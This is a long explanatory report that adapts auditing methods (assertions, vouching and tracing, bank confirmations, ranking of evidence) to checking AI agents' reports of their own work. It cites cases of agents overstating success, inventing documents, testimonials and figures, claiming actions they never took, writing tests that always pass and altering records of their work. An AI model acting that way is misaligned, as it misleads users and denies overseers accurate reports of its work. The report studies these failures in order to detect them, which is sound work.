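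The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a broader version of the argument in 2026. As Smyth and colleagues summarise it, agents oversell incomplete work because they pursue "apparent success" instead of actual success or honesty. Greenblatt doesn't think that they usually plan to deceive. He suspects they learned a loose mixture of habits that scored well in training, especially on tasks that graders found hard to check. If so, agents should overstate most when the work is difficult and hard to verify. Greenblatt's experience fits this, but he gave agents unusually hard tasks, so it is weak evidence about routine work. METR also found more cheating on its hardest tasks, which is consistent with the argument, though an agent has more reason to cheat on any task it can't do.

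Another explanation is that agents learned the wrong goal even though their training never rewarded a false claim. Suppose in every training task the agent either finished the work and reported success, or failed and scored nothing. A model that learned to finish tasks and a model that learned to produce convincing success reports would have scored equally well. The difference would appear only when an agent was given a task it could not finish but could still describe as finished.

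Some agents seem to write what a success story normally contains, though direct evidence for this is thin. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes agents that sent emails to promote their project and invented both teachers who were using it and their testimonials. One agent's only recorded reasoning for its made-up figures was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". That looks more like filling in an expected part of a sales email than a plan to deceive, but training that directly rewarded persuasive emails could have produced the same behaviour.

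Finally, an agent may lose track of what it did. Transluce tested o3 before its release and found that it often described actions it could not have taken. According to a summary on the programmers' site SegmentFault, o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers over. Transluce suggested that this happened partly because the software discarded the model's reasoning after each answer, so o3 no longer had it when the user asked how it had reached a result. That would explain why o3 could not answer correctly, but not why it made up a laptop instead of saying that it could not answer.

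Agents losing track of their work can't explain every case. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the agents that made up a missing document had a record of the failed download in front of them. The collections in OverclaimBench were also small enough to read all at once, though that doesn't prove the agents kept track of what they had read.

### Telling the explanations apart

A researcher could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether false reports became rarer.

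| Change | Training rewarded false claims | Agent learned the wrong goal | Agent lost track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent an accurate list of its actions just before it reports | Little effect | Little effect | Far fewer false reports |
| Train a new copy with a grader that false claims can't fool | Far fewer false reports | Little effect, unless some tasks are impossible | Little effect |
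| Count the errors that make the agent's work look worse than it was | Few | Few | About as many as favourable errors |

The last test is easy to run because it needs only existing transcripts, but OverclaimBench's results can't settle it, because its judge looked for misleading claims only in incomplete reviews. If an agent read every file and then reported that it had missed some, the benchmark recorded a complete review. Even if errors did lean towards good news, that would not prove a motive, since an agent that forgot what it had done might fill the gaps with the usual ending of such reports.

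Asking the agent afterwards may also help. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to follow its answer with a separate message admitting any misbehaviour. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives the results of five tests for made-up information. The model made something up and admitted it in 39.2 percent of cases, and failed to admit it in only 2.9 percent. It could hardly have confessed so often without some idea of what it had done. But in another 11 percent of cases it confessed to inventing something when it had not, so a confession does not prove that the model made something up.

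A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of its intent than it looks. Anthropic tested how often Claude's reasoning revealed what had influenced its answer. Even after much extra training, the reasoning of an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so no more than 28 percent of the time on one test and 20 percent on another. So a model may have planned to deceive even if its written reasoning contains no such plan.

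### Whether methods for fraud apply to agents

This uncertainty might suggest that a checker should ignore fraud and use only methods for finding honest mistakes in agents' reports. On this argument, auditors need special methods for fraud because people who commit it conceal it, but nobody has proved that agents intend to deceive.

Auditors need different methods when someone is concealing a misstatement. If a clerk types $900 for a $90 sale, the invoice still shows $90, and an auditor who compares the two will find the error. At McKesson & Robbins, the same comparison found nothing because the invoices were forged.

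It is also broadly true that nobody has proved intent in agents. Halstead and Westover would object that o3-mini's reasoning often showed deliberate deception, and in those cases the evidence is fairly strong. But most false success reports come without such a record. Auditors can't observe managers' intentions either. US auditing rules require them to look for deliberate acts that could leave the accounts materially wrong, but not to decide whether someone has committed fraud in the legal sense.

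A checker can define concealment by its effect on the record, without knowing what the agent intended. An agent has concealed a gap if something it wrote or did makes an ordinary check less likely to find that gap. For example, running the tests may reveal that an agent left part of a program unwritten, but not if the agent also wrote a test that passes whatever the program does. The checker then needs evidence that the agent could not have influenced, as an auditor does in a fraud case, whether the agent wrote that test out of bad habit, out of confusion or on purpose.

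A checker also needs to know whether errors tend to go in one direction, and can find that out without knowing their cause. Suppose 200 of the invented company's 10,000 monthly reports are wrong, each by $200. If each error is equally likely to overstate or understate the work, most of the errors cancel, and the monthly total of $2,000,000 will typically be wrong by about $2,800, or 0.14 percent. If all 200 overstate the work, the total is $40,000 too high, or 2 percent. In that case, the company should spend most of its checking on reports that claim success, because the reports that admit failure are probably true.

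Intent still matters for predicting what an agent will do when the checks change. Suppose the company starts to require a list of every file the agent opened, taken from the harness's log. Three agents whose earlier records were identical could respond differently. An agent that had lost track of its work now has the facts in front of it, and its reports should improve. An agent that learned to produce whatever looks successful might open every file, read one line of each and truthfully report that it had opened them all. An agent that was deliberately deceiving its users might behave well only where it expected a check. Far more of the finance chiefs would cut research than alter an assumption that an auditor might question, which suggests that the risk of agents working around checks is real.

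But the company can act without settling what the agent intends. It can introduce the new check for some tasks and not for others, then have a person redo a small random sample from each group without telling the agent. If reports pass the new check more often but the work is no better, the agent has adapted to the check, and the company needs a different one.

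## Splitting a report into claims that can be tested

Before auditors test accounts, they split them into assertions, which are single claims that evidence can support or contradict. A balance-sheet line such as "$10 million owed by customers" contains several: that the customers exist and owe the money, that they owe it to this company, that no customer is missing from the total, and that $10 million is a fair estimate of what they will pay. Any of these could be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence. For example, a letter from a customer may confirm that a debt exists but doesn't show that the customer can pay it.

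The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, sorts assertions into five categories. International standards use a longer list, which ACCA's *The audit of assertions*, a guide for students from a professional body for accountants, explains with a test for each. These are the main ones:

| Assertion | Meaning | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | A recorded sale really happened | Pick entries in the sales ledger and look for the orders and delivery notes |
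| Existence | A recorded asset or debt is real | Inspect the machine, or write to the customer |
| Completeness | Nothing that belongs in the accounts is missing | Pick customers' orders and look for them in the ledger |
| Accuracy and valuation | The amounts are right | Redo the calculations on invoices |
| Cut-off | A sale is in the right period | Compare the last delivery notes of the year with the invoices |
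| Rights | The company owns or controls the asset | Read the title deeds |
| Classification | An item is in the right account | Check that raw materials are not listed under repairs |

### Vouching and tracing

Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions. To check that recorded sales happened, they start from an entry in the accounts and look for the evidence behind it, which is called vouching. To check that no sales were left out, they start from the evidence and look for the matching entry in the accounts, which is called tracing. UWorld, an exam-preparation company, warns that the American accountancy exam sometimes uses "trace" to mean "vouch".

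Suppose a small wholesaler has these records for one week:

| Customer | Delivery note | Sales ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | $400 | $400 |
| Brook | $650 | $650 |
| Clay | $700 | No entry |
| Dunn | $300 | $300 |
| Ellis | None | $900 |

The ledger shows sales of $2,250, but the company delivered goods worth $2,050. An auditor who vouches all four ledger entries finds no delivery note for Ellis and discovers the invented sale. But Clay has no ledger entry, so this auditor never learns of the missing $700. An auditor who traces all four delivery notes discovers that Clay is missing from the ledger, but does not find the invented sale to Ellis.

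Vouching picks sales from the ledger, so it can only find recorded sales that have no delivery note, while tracing picks sales from the delivery notes and can only find those missing from the ledger. A larger sample doesn't change which kind of error each test can find. The Clay sale is not in the ledger, so vouching cannot find it however many sales are checked.

Auditors choose the direction of a test according to the error they are looking for. Managers who want to show a high profit have reason to overstate sales and understate debts. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2017), issued by the Irish audit regulator IAASA, says that testing recorded debts is not relevant when the auditor is looking for understatement. The auditor can start instead from unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and payments the company made after the year ended.

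Tracing also fails if the starting records are incomplete. If the wholesaler had delivered goods without writing a delivery note, the sale could be missing from both columns. When a client keeps no delivery notes or orders, ACCA suggests identifying sales from movements of goods out of stock or from purchase records. Auditors can also test the company's procedures for recording sales. *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, guidance from the Australian standard-setter AUASB, says this may be the best response to a risk of missing revenue, while direct tests of the entries may suit a risk of invented revenue.

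### A report of four sentences

The same method works on an agent's report. In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to do six things: add an export button to a website's invoices page, add the same button to the mobile version, leave cancelled invoices out of the export, run the tests, put the change in pull request 88, and update the user manual. The agent reports:

"I added an export button to the invoices page. The export leaves out cancelled invoices. All 42 tests pass on the final version. The change is in pull request 88."

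These four sentences contain seven claims, and a reader would infer an eighth.

| Claim | Assertion | Record that would test it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoices page has an export button | Existence | The finished page, open in a browser | Vouching |
| This agent added it | Rights | The files before and after the work | Vouching |
| The export leaves out cancelled invoices | Accuracy | An export of test data that include a cancelled invoice | Vouching |
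| The tests ran | Occurrence | The test command in the transcript | Vouching |
| All 42 passed | Accuracy | The full output of that command | Vouching |
| They ran on the final version | Cut-off | The times of the test run and the last edit | Vouching |
| The change is in pull request 88 | Classification | The list of changes in that pull request | Vouching |
| Nothing the user asked for is missing (implied) | Completeness | The user's request | Tracing |

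The rights assertion fits agent reports least well. An auditor uses it to ask whether the company owns an asset, and the closest question for an agent is whether it did the work it takes credit for.

If all seven explicit claims are true, a checker who vouches each one finds no errors. Yet the agent never touched the mobile version or the manual, so two of the user's six requests remain undone. Nothing in the report leads to the manual, just as no ledger entry led to Clay. To find the gap, the checker has to take each item in the request and look for it in the finished work and the report.

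The checker has to take this list from the user's request, not from the agent's plan. If the agent wrote its own to-do list and completed every item, tracing from that list would miss anything the user requested that the agent had left off. Asking the agent to do the tracing is not enough either. In a case from Tang and colleagues, a user told an agent to verify a task again, item by item. The agent replied that 10 out of 10 tasks were in place and the feature worked from end to end. The user then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column it needed.

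A checker can also trace from the transcript to the report, to find things the agent did or saw but didn't mention. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build and improve other agents, describes a report that needs checking in both directions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test tasks had scored zero in every round. Its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them, which a checker could find by vouching. The model also left out four results that it had recorded as getting worse in the version it delivered. Only someone who started from those records would notice the omission.

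When an agent reviews files, the list can be the contents of the folder. Smyth and colleagues used this method to find undisclosed gaps in more than a quarter of incomplete reviews. In one security audit, for example, GPT-5.6-terra did not open 25 of the 100 files and did not mention them.

### Which claims turn out to be wrong

Yang and colleagues studied how agents' claims about their work go wrong. They started from 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had marked as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted a problem with it. This left 395 disputed claims. They could classify 339 of these, which they sorted into eleven subtypes in four categories. Yang and colleagues don't use auditors' terms, but most of their subtypes closely resemble one of the assertions.

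| Category | Subtype | Claims | Nearest assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | Wrong number | 11 | Accuracy |
| | Wrong account of an action | 13 | Occurrence |
| | Wrong result of a check | 21 | Accuracy |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Wrong source | 3 | Classification |
| | Wrong object | 13 | Classification |
| | Wrong version | 12 | Cut-off |
| Overstated success (69.3%) | Part of the work is missing or faulty | 110 | Completeness |
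| | Work fails under a promised condition | 71 | Valuation |
| | Partial result offered as proof | 56 | Existence |
| Faulty explanations (12.4%) | Unproven cause | 25 | None |
| | Wrong technical rule | 17 | None |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to several categories.

One agent made a cut-off error when it reported that a fix was "already on that PR". The pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. Another agent overstated its success after raising a program's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000. It told the user to refresh the page to see every finding, but the page still requested only 100 results at a time. A third agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and saw the plugin start in 19 milliseconds. It assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung when the user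 tried it right away.

The largest subtype mostly calls for tracing, even though the agent made an explicit claim. One agent changed a form, checked that the program still built and reported "All changes are in place", but it had not changed the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries. A checker who vouched for the edited form would have found a real edit. To find the unchanged controls, the checker had to start from what the user wanted and look for every part of the page this affected.

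These proportions describe problems that users noticed and agents admitted, so they probably underrepresent errors that are hard to notice. Every case also began with a claim by the agent. If an agent had never mentioned the manual, the user would have had no claim to challenge, and the taxonomy has no subtype for that kind of omission.

### Checking claims automatically

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check reports. It receives a report and the transcript up to that point, picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the transcript. It labels a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond the evidence, and faithful otherwise. It also quotes the evidence for its decision. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it found any unfaithful claims.

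They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. One researcher had labelled the claims and another had verified the labels. The published percentages imply that 484 claims were unfaithful and 1,872 were faithful.

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
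| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines two kinds of mistake. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, which for FaithDetector is 421 out of 463, or 90.93 percent. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it flags, 421 out of 484, or 86.98 percent. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

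This gives 88.91 percent for the unfaithful claims. The same calculation gives 97.21 percent for the faithful claims. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 93.06 percent, so it gives both groups equal weight even though faithful claims are almost four times as common. A program that never flagged anything would classify about 79 percent of these claims correctly, but its F1 for unfaithful claims would be zero and its macro-F1 only about 44 percent.

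FaithDetector's lead of 12.64 points (95 percent confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49) is too large to be chance. The experiment doesn't show how much of the lead came from the taxonomy, because FaithDetector also had more detailed instructions and a fixed answer format. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. FaithDetector detected that the user had to press a "Load more" button, while the plain prompt turned up nothing clearly wrong. FaithDetector could also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a certain file because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

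If the invented company's 10,000 monthly reports resembled these, FaithDetector would flag about 11,300 claims. About 1,000 of those would be false alarms, and it would miss about 1,500 unfaithful claims. The company would still need people to examine the flags that mattered.

Yang and colleagues left 56 of the 395 disputed claims out of the taxonomy because the records did not show the state of the work at the time. Some records lacked code, images or information about the running program, and the researchers could not rebuild the original systems from the transcripts. They also excluded unresolved claims when they scored FaithDetector, so its 93 percent score applies only to claims that the transcript could settle. The score also depends on whether the transcript can be trusted.

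FaithDetector starts from the claims in a report, as auditors do when they vouch, so an agent could pass it by claiming less. Yang and colleagues warn that a score based only on the absence of false claims favours reports that leave things out. They suggest testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. The work should score the same each time, and only the accurate report should get full marks for reporting. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added an explanatory label in seven places but had left one unfinished. An accurate correction would name the unfinished place and keep the rest of the claim, while withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the work the agent had finished.

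### LEDGER

Someone checking a claim by hand may have to search a transcript of hundreds of steps. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that arranges the transcript as a graph, a diagram of items joined by arrows. The bottom layer holds the messages, tool calls and results, which an ordinary program copies from the session. A language model groups these into pieces of evidence, such as a command with its output or a file the agent produced. The model then groups the evidence into phases of work, such as inspecting, validating or making a final claim.

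The model also draws six kinds of arrow, which show that a requirement framed some work, a step used a file, a step produced a file, a result informed a later step, a test checked a change, or a finding supports a claim. A reviewer can vouch for a claim by following the "supports" arrows back to the original records. Kim and colleagues also suggest checking whether the phases cover the requested work, which is a form of tracing, but they leave marking unsupported claims to future versions.

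They tried LEDGER on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analysed hourly air-quality data, and the graph linked the daily pattern it reported to a table and a plot, and linked those to a script that had failed and been repaired. In the other, the agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a software library, and mentioned one passing test run in its closing message. The graph showed that an earlier run had covered the function's ordinary behaviour, and that a later test covered a safeguard the agent had added since.

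These examples show what a reviewer can look up, but Kim and colleagues did not measure whether LEDGER helps reviewers catch more false claims or work faster. The model that draws the arrows can also make mistakes, and a wrong "supports" arrow might make a false claim look well founded. For that reason, the tool keeps the original records available, and Kim and colleagues call the graph an aid to the audit and not a source of truth.

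### Work without a list of requirements

Tracing requires a list of what the work should contain. Much valuable work has no such list, because someone who asks for a market analysis or a more attractive home page often can't say in advance what it should include.

The user and the agent can sometimes write the list together before the work begins. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks adapted from freelance jobs on Upwork. Each job had paid at least $4,000 and began with an incomplete request. The agent could question a simulated client before writing any code, and it passed a task only if its program passed every acceptance test.

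| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62 percent of the gap between the incomplete request and the full requirements for Luna, and 52 percent for GLM. These figures measure the finished programs rather than the quality of a checker's list, but they suggest that clients can supply much of what a first request leaves out. The simulated client had an advantage because it already held the complete requirements, while real clients may discover what they want only as they go along. About 69 percent of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the original conversations, so a list written at that point would have missed the rest. Li and colleagues also left out design work that was difficult to judge objectively,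 and a list is hardest to write for that kind of work.

A language model could write the list instead, but so far such lists have had large gaps. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared checklists from several automatic methods with ones that people had written for the same requests. The best method recovered only 53.8 percent of the human criteria, even with some human-written criteria to build on. A checker using that method's lists would not look for the rest, even if an agent had skipped them. When choosing the better of two answers, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people 58 percent of the time using its own checklist and 85 percent using a human one.

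Some of the generated checklists would have penalised an honest agent. One task was to write a program that converts every possible query from one database language to another, which is unrealistic. The human-written checklist required the agent to admit this. The generated checklist was written as if the task were possible, so the judge rejected an answer that admitted the problem and accepted one that claimed to handle every case.

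The models in that study are no longer the newest, and later results are mixed. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which covers financial research, simpler methods named between 47 and 95 percent of the points on experts' checklists, depending on the method and the benchmark. They did much worse when they also had to give the expected value, such as the correct profit figure. The best of them matched between 32.5 and 46.4 percent of the experts' criteria, and FinAutoRubric's own method matched between 40.7 and 80.8 percent. A list without values is still useful for tracing, because the checker can see from it that the profit figure should be there, but they have to find the correct figure elsewhere.

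Even experts may be unable to list everything that matters. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, notes that qualities such as judgment and persuasiveness may be hard to capture in criteria fixed in advance. A checker could compare every case an agent cites in a legal brief with its source, and trace facts from the client's documents to the brief to see which ones the agent ignored. Neither test would reveal a stronger argument that the agent missed.

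## Which evidence counts and who controls it

An auditor who has split the accounts into assertions needs evidence for each one. Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, the evidence must be relevant, meaning that it bears on the assertion in question, and it must be reliable. Reliability depends largely on who produced the evidence and how it reached the auditor. The standard gives these general rules:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside it.
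- Evidence that the auditor gets directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives indirectly.
- An original document is more reliable than a photocopy or scan, which is only as good as the controls over the copying.
- The company's own records are more reliable when it has effective controls over them, such as limits on who can edit them.
- Asking the company's managers or staff is never enough by itself to support an assertion.

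The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, publishes a British version of the international standard, *ISA (UK) 500* (2020). It has similar rules and says more about the last one. Asking questions may reveal a misstatement, but the answers alone ordinarily can't show that there is none. Likewise, if an agent admits that it skipped half the files, the user has learned something useful, but a claim that it read them all still needs checking.

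The international standard also ranks written evidence above spoken evidence, with the example that a record written during a meeting is more reliable than a later spoken account of it. All these rules have exceptions under the standard, since an outside source may be independent and still not know the answer. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, is revising this one. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) are open for comment until 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final version.

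Under AS 1105, an auditor can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. The auditors of McKesson & Robbins had many documents that agreed with each other, but Coster's group was the source of all of them.

### Confirmation

In a confirmation, the auditor writes to an outside party about a claimed fact and gets the reply directly. The current US standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Suppose a company's accounts show $3 million in a bank account. The auditor would proceed like this:

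1. The auditor, not the company, chooses which accounts to confirm. The auditor also finds someone at the bank who would know the balance and makes sure the address is right.
2. The auditor writes the request. It can state the $3 million and ask whether the bank agrees, or leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may give better evidence, because the bank has to look up the figure, but fewer recipients may reply.
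3. The auditor sends the request straight to the bank, and the bank replies straight to the auditor. If the reply goes to the company instead, the auditor asks the bank to send it again.
4. The auditor looks for signs that someone intercepted or changed the messages, such as a reply from a different address, a missing signature or no trace of the original request.
5. If the bank gives a different balance, the auditor finds out why. If it doesn't reply, the auditor follows up and then tries another method, such as viewing the account on the bank's own secure website. A reply by telephone counts as no reply.

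The auditor may use another firm to carry the messages electronically, unless the company can override that firm's safeguards against tampering.

According to the notice in the Federal Register (2023), the standard introduced a requirement that auditors confirm cash held by outside parties or get equally direct evidence by looking at those parties' own records. The rule for money owed by customers is similar, but if experience shows that customers don't reply, the auditor can use other evidence, such as later payments and carriers' shipping papers.

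Auditors can also ask recipients to reply only if they disagree with a figure, which is called negative confirmation. No reply may mean that the figure is right or that nobody opened the letter, so the PCAOB doesn't accept negative confirmations as sufficient on their own. A company has the same problem if it assumes its agents' refunds went out unless a customer complains.

### Two missing bank balances

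Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, collapsed in December 2003, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued it that month. The SEC's *Complaint* (2003) describes a Bank of America account in New York that supposedly held €3.95 billion for Bonlat, a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. The account did not exist. ICMR's business-school case study, *PARMALAT How the Milk Spilled*, puts the supposed balance at about 38 percent of Parmalat's assets.

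Bonlat's auditors, Grant Thornton, had approved its 2002 accounts based on a letter that appeared to come from the bank. CFO's *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* reported at the time that the letter was dated 6 March 2003 and certified the balance at the end of 2002. Just Food's *Italy Parmalat reported to be heading for bankruptcy* cited an Italian newspaper's report that Parmalat had apparently forged the letter by scanning the bank's logo. According to the ICMR case study, the auditors said that Bonlat itself had shown them the letter. If so, the letter bore an outside party's name but reached the auditors through the company.

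The fraud came to light when the auditors wrote to Bank of America directly. The bank replied that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the March letter was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*. The earlier answer about the same account, which had come through the company, was the opposite. The fraud had been going on since at least 1997, according to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint*.

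Parmalat also shows that a simple question can expose a fraud. Ten days before the company admitted the shortfall, its chairman and his son met a New York investment firm. When the firm's representative remarked on how much cash the accounts showed, the son replied that the cash was not there.

In 2020, Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed because €1.9 billion was missing, about a quarter of its balance sheet. A trustee was supposedly holding the money for Wirecard in Asian bank accounts. The Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 Wirecard's auditors, EY, did not ask a Singapore bank directly about money supposedly held there, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. By 2020 the money was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines, but both said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents with their names on them were false.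 EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. Singapore later charged the trustee's director with falsifying letters about the balances.

Wirecard had brought the trustee, nominally an outside party, into the arrangement. The trustee was an intermediary between the auditors and the bank, and only the bank could confirm what was in the accounts. An auditor who followed the steps in AS 2310 would have written to the bank.

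Evidence sent directly to auditors can still be unreliable. At McKesson & Robbins, the suppliers' letters came straight to the auditors, but Coster's group controlled the suppliers. AS 2310 has separate guidance for this problem, under which auditors should consider anything they know about whether the other party is biased or has a reason to mislead them.

American auditors now also have a rule for electronic documents that come from outside the company but reach them through it. They must find out where such a document came from and how the company handled it. They must then test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should have prevented a change. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

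Agents' reports need a similar rule. Some of the agents that Guo and colleagues tested invented files and presented them as downloads. If an agent attaches a bank's receipt to its report, the checker should get the receipt directly from the bank, because the agent could have invented the attached copy.

### What happens when someone else reports the same income

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment that measured how often people hide income, with and without an outside record of it. The researchers took a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and randomly chose half for a thorough audit of their 2007 tax returns. The other half were not audited. Taxpayers had no warning of the audits when they filed. The researchers later sent letters threatening audits to see whether people would report more income.

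Employers as well as taxpayers report some types of income, such as wages, to the tax authority. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that people hid between 0.2 and 0.9 percent of these types of income, but about 37 percent of the income that only they reported. This self-reported income made up only about 5 percent of all income but 87 percent of the evasion that the auditors found.

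The researchers randomised who was audited, not which income had an outside record, so some of the gap may come from differences between wage earners and business owners. The audits also probably missed some unrecorded cash income, so the 37 percent may be too low. Even so, only a very large difference in honesty could explain a gap of this size. It is more likely that most people don't hide income when the authority already has the figure.

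Taxpayers know that their employers report their wages, but an agent may not know who else can see its work. An outside record might therefore help a checker catch an agent's false reports without making them rarer. In Advani's telecom tasks, the simulated customer could see the result, and only 3 percent of failures ended in a false success report. This fits the Danish pattern but can't separate these two effects either.

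### Ranking the evidence for an agent's claim

The same rules can rank the evidence for an agent's claim, starting with the kind over which the agent has most control.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | What the agent claims, including any gaps it admits | Whether the claims are true | A minute of reading |
| Files the agent wrote | That the files exist, and what is in them | Whether the contents are true | A few minutes |
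| Tests the agent wrote or could alter | That the work passes those tests | Anything the tests don't cover | Little to run, more to read |
| The harness's record | What the agent did and what its tools returned | Effects that the tools did not report | Little for a program to search, up to half an hour for a person |
| The end state, if someone else queries it | The condition of the system now | How it got that way, and whether that is what the user needed | Setting up a query for each type of task, then very little |
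| An outside party's record | That the work had an effect outside the company | Whether the work was right | Getting access, and sometimes waiting days |
| Re-performance | Whether a second attempt gives the same result | Mistakes that both attempts share | Up to the cost of the whole task |

The agent's report, files and tests can all agree and still be wrong, because the agent produced them. A checker can learn more from the agent's tests by breaking the program on purpose and running the tests again. If they still pass, they don't test the part that the checker broke. Tests are much better evidence if somebody else wrote them and the agent could not see or change them.

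The harness records events as they happen, while the agent writes its report afterward. When an agent copies a test result into its report, the original is in the harness's record. Under the PCAOB's rules, a company's own records are only as reliable as the controls over them. For the harness's record, the most important control is the limit on who can edit it. Agents have sometimes altered records of their own work, so the harness must keep its record where the agent can't reach it.

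A transcript also contains the agent's own messages, which can mislead readers. Advani gave 295 transcripts from tau2-bench to five AI judges and measured the chance that each judge would rate a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best score was only 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani removed the agent's closing message. The same judge scored 0.576 with the message included. Four of the five judges did better without the message, though most of the differences were small enough to be chance. Showing the judges the correct outcome of the task hardly helped.

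According to Advani, the judges took confident wording as evidence that the work was complete. They scored transcripts as more complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. These judges are no longer the newest models, and FaithDetector did far better on a different set of transcripts. For simple claims, though, a checker can avoid the problem by using an ordinary program that examines only the recorded actions. If an agent says it sent a refund and the record contains no action that could have sent one, the claim is false.

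A checker should look up the end state using their own login and a query that the agent didn't write. A checking script supplied by the agent is like an intermediary that the audited company controls, which AS 2310 doesn't allow auditors to use for confirmation requests. The checker should also wait until the agent has stopped, because an agent can complete a task and then accidentally undo it. It helps to look up the result before reading the agent's report, much as a bank fills in a confirmation form on which the auditor has left the balance blank.

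An outside party's record is usually harder for an agent to influence than anything inside the company. But outside records exist only for work that affects someone outside, such as a payment, a delivery or a published page. If an agent reorganises a company's files, no outsider has a record of it.

In re-performance, someone else does the work again without relying on the first attempt. This is the best evidence on questions of judgement, such as whether a contract contains a risky clause. But it doesn't show that the first agent carried out its decision, and a second agent may repeat the first one's mistake, especially if it isn't very independent of the first.

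### A refund checked at each level

In an invented example, a customer cancels a $450 airline ticket and asks for a refund. The airline's agent reports, "I verified your identity and refunded $400 to your card, the full amount due under the fare rules." The agent also wrote a note in the customer's file that says "Refund of $400 issued", and a test that checks whether the note exists.

A checker who reads the report learns only what the agent claims. The note repeats the claim, and the test passes because the note is there. The report, the note and the test result would all be the same whether or not any money had moved.

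The harness's record shows whether the agent used the refund tool, what the tool returned, and whether the agent checked the customer's identity first. The airline's database shows whether it now lists a $400 refund. An outside company, the payment processor, sends the money to the customer's card. If the customer has closed the card account, the processor may reject the payment while the airline's database still lists the refund. Only the processor's records would show the rejection.

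All of these records could agree on $400 even if the fare rules allowed only $340. To find that mistake, someone has to read the rules and recalculate the refund. Re-performance here means repeating the decision, because sending the money again would create another error.

The table shows which evidence would reveal each of five possible faults.

| Evidence | Agent never used the refund tool | Tool returned an error | Processor rejected the payment | Wrong amount | No identity check |
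|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, note and agent's test | No | No | No | No | No |
| Harness's record | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Airline's database | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Processor's record | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Working out the refund again | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The processor's record is the most reliable evidence that the customer was paid, but it can't show whether the agent checked the customer's identity. The harness's record can show this, even though it comes from inside the airline. So a checker can't just choose the highest-ranked evidence, because it may be irrelevant to the claim.

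### Work that passes the check but is still wrong

Checks on the end state may be weaker than they look. Someone first has to specify the correct end state, and if the specification requires only that a refund exist, a refund of the wrong amount will pass. The check can also pass work that reached the right result in the wrong way, like the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found.

Both points are correct, and they are good reasons to combine checks. Suppose the airline has 100 false refund reports. In 45 of them the agent never used the refund tool, in 25 the tool returned an error, in 10 the processor rejected the payment, in 15 the amount was wrong, and in 5 the agent skipped the identity check. These proportions are invented, but they show how much each check adds:

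| Checks used | False reports caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Airline's database | 70 |
| Harness's record | 75 |
| Processor's record | 80 |
| Harness's record and processor's record | 85 |
| Both of these, and working out the refund again | 100 |

Adding the airline's database to the harness's record would catch nothing more here, because the database shows only two of the faults and the harness's record already shows both. The processor's record adds 10 because it shows something that happened after the agent had stopped.

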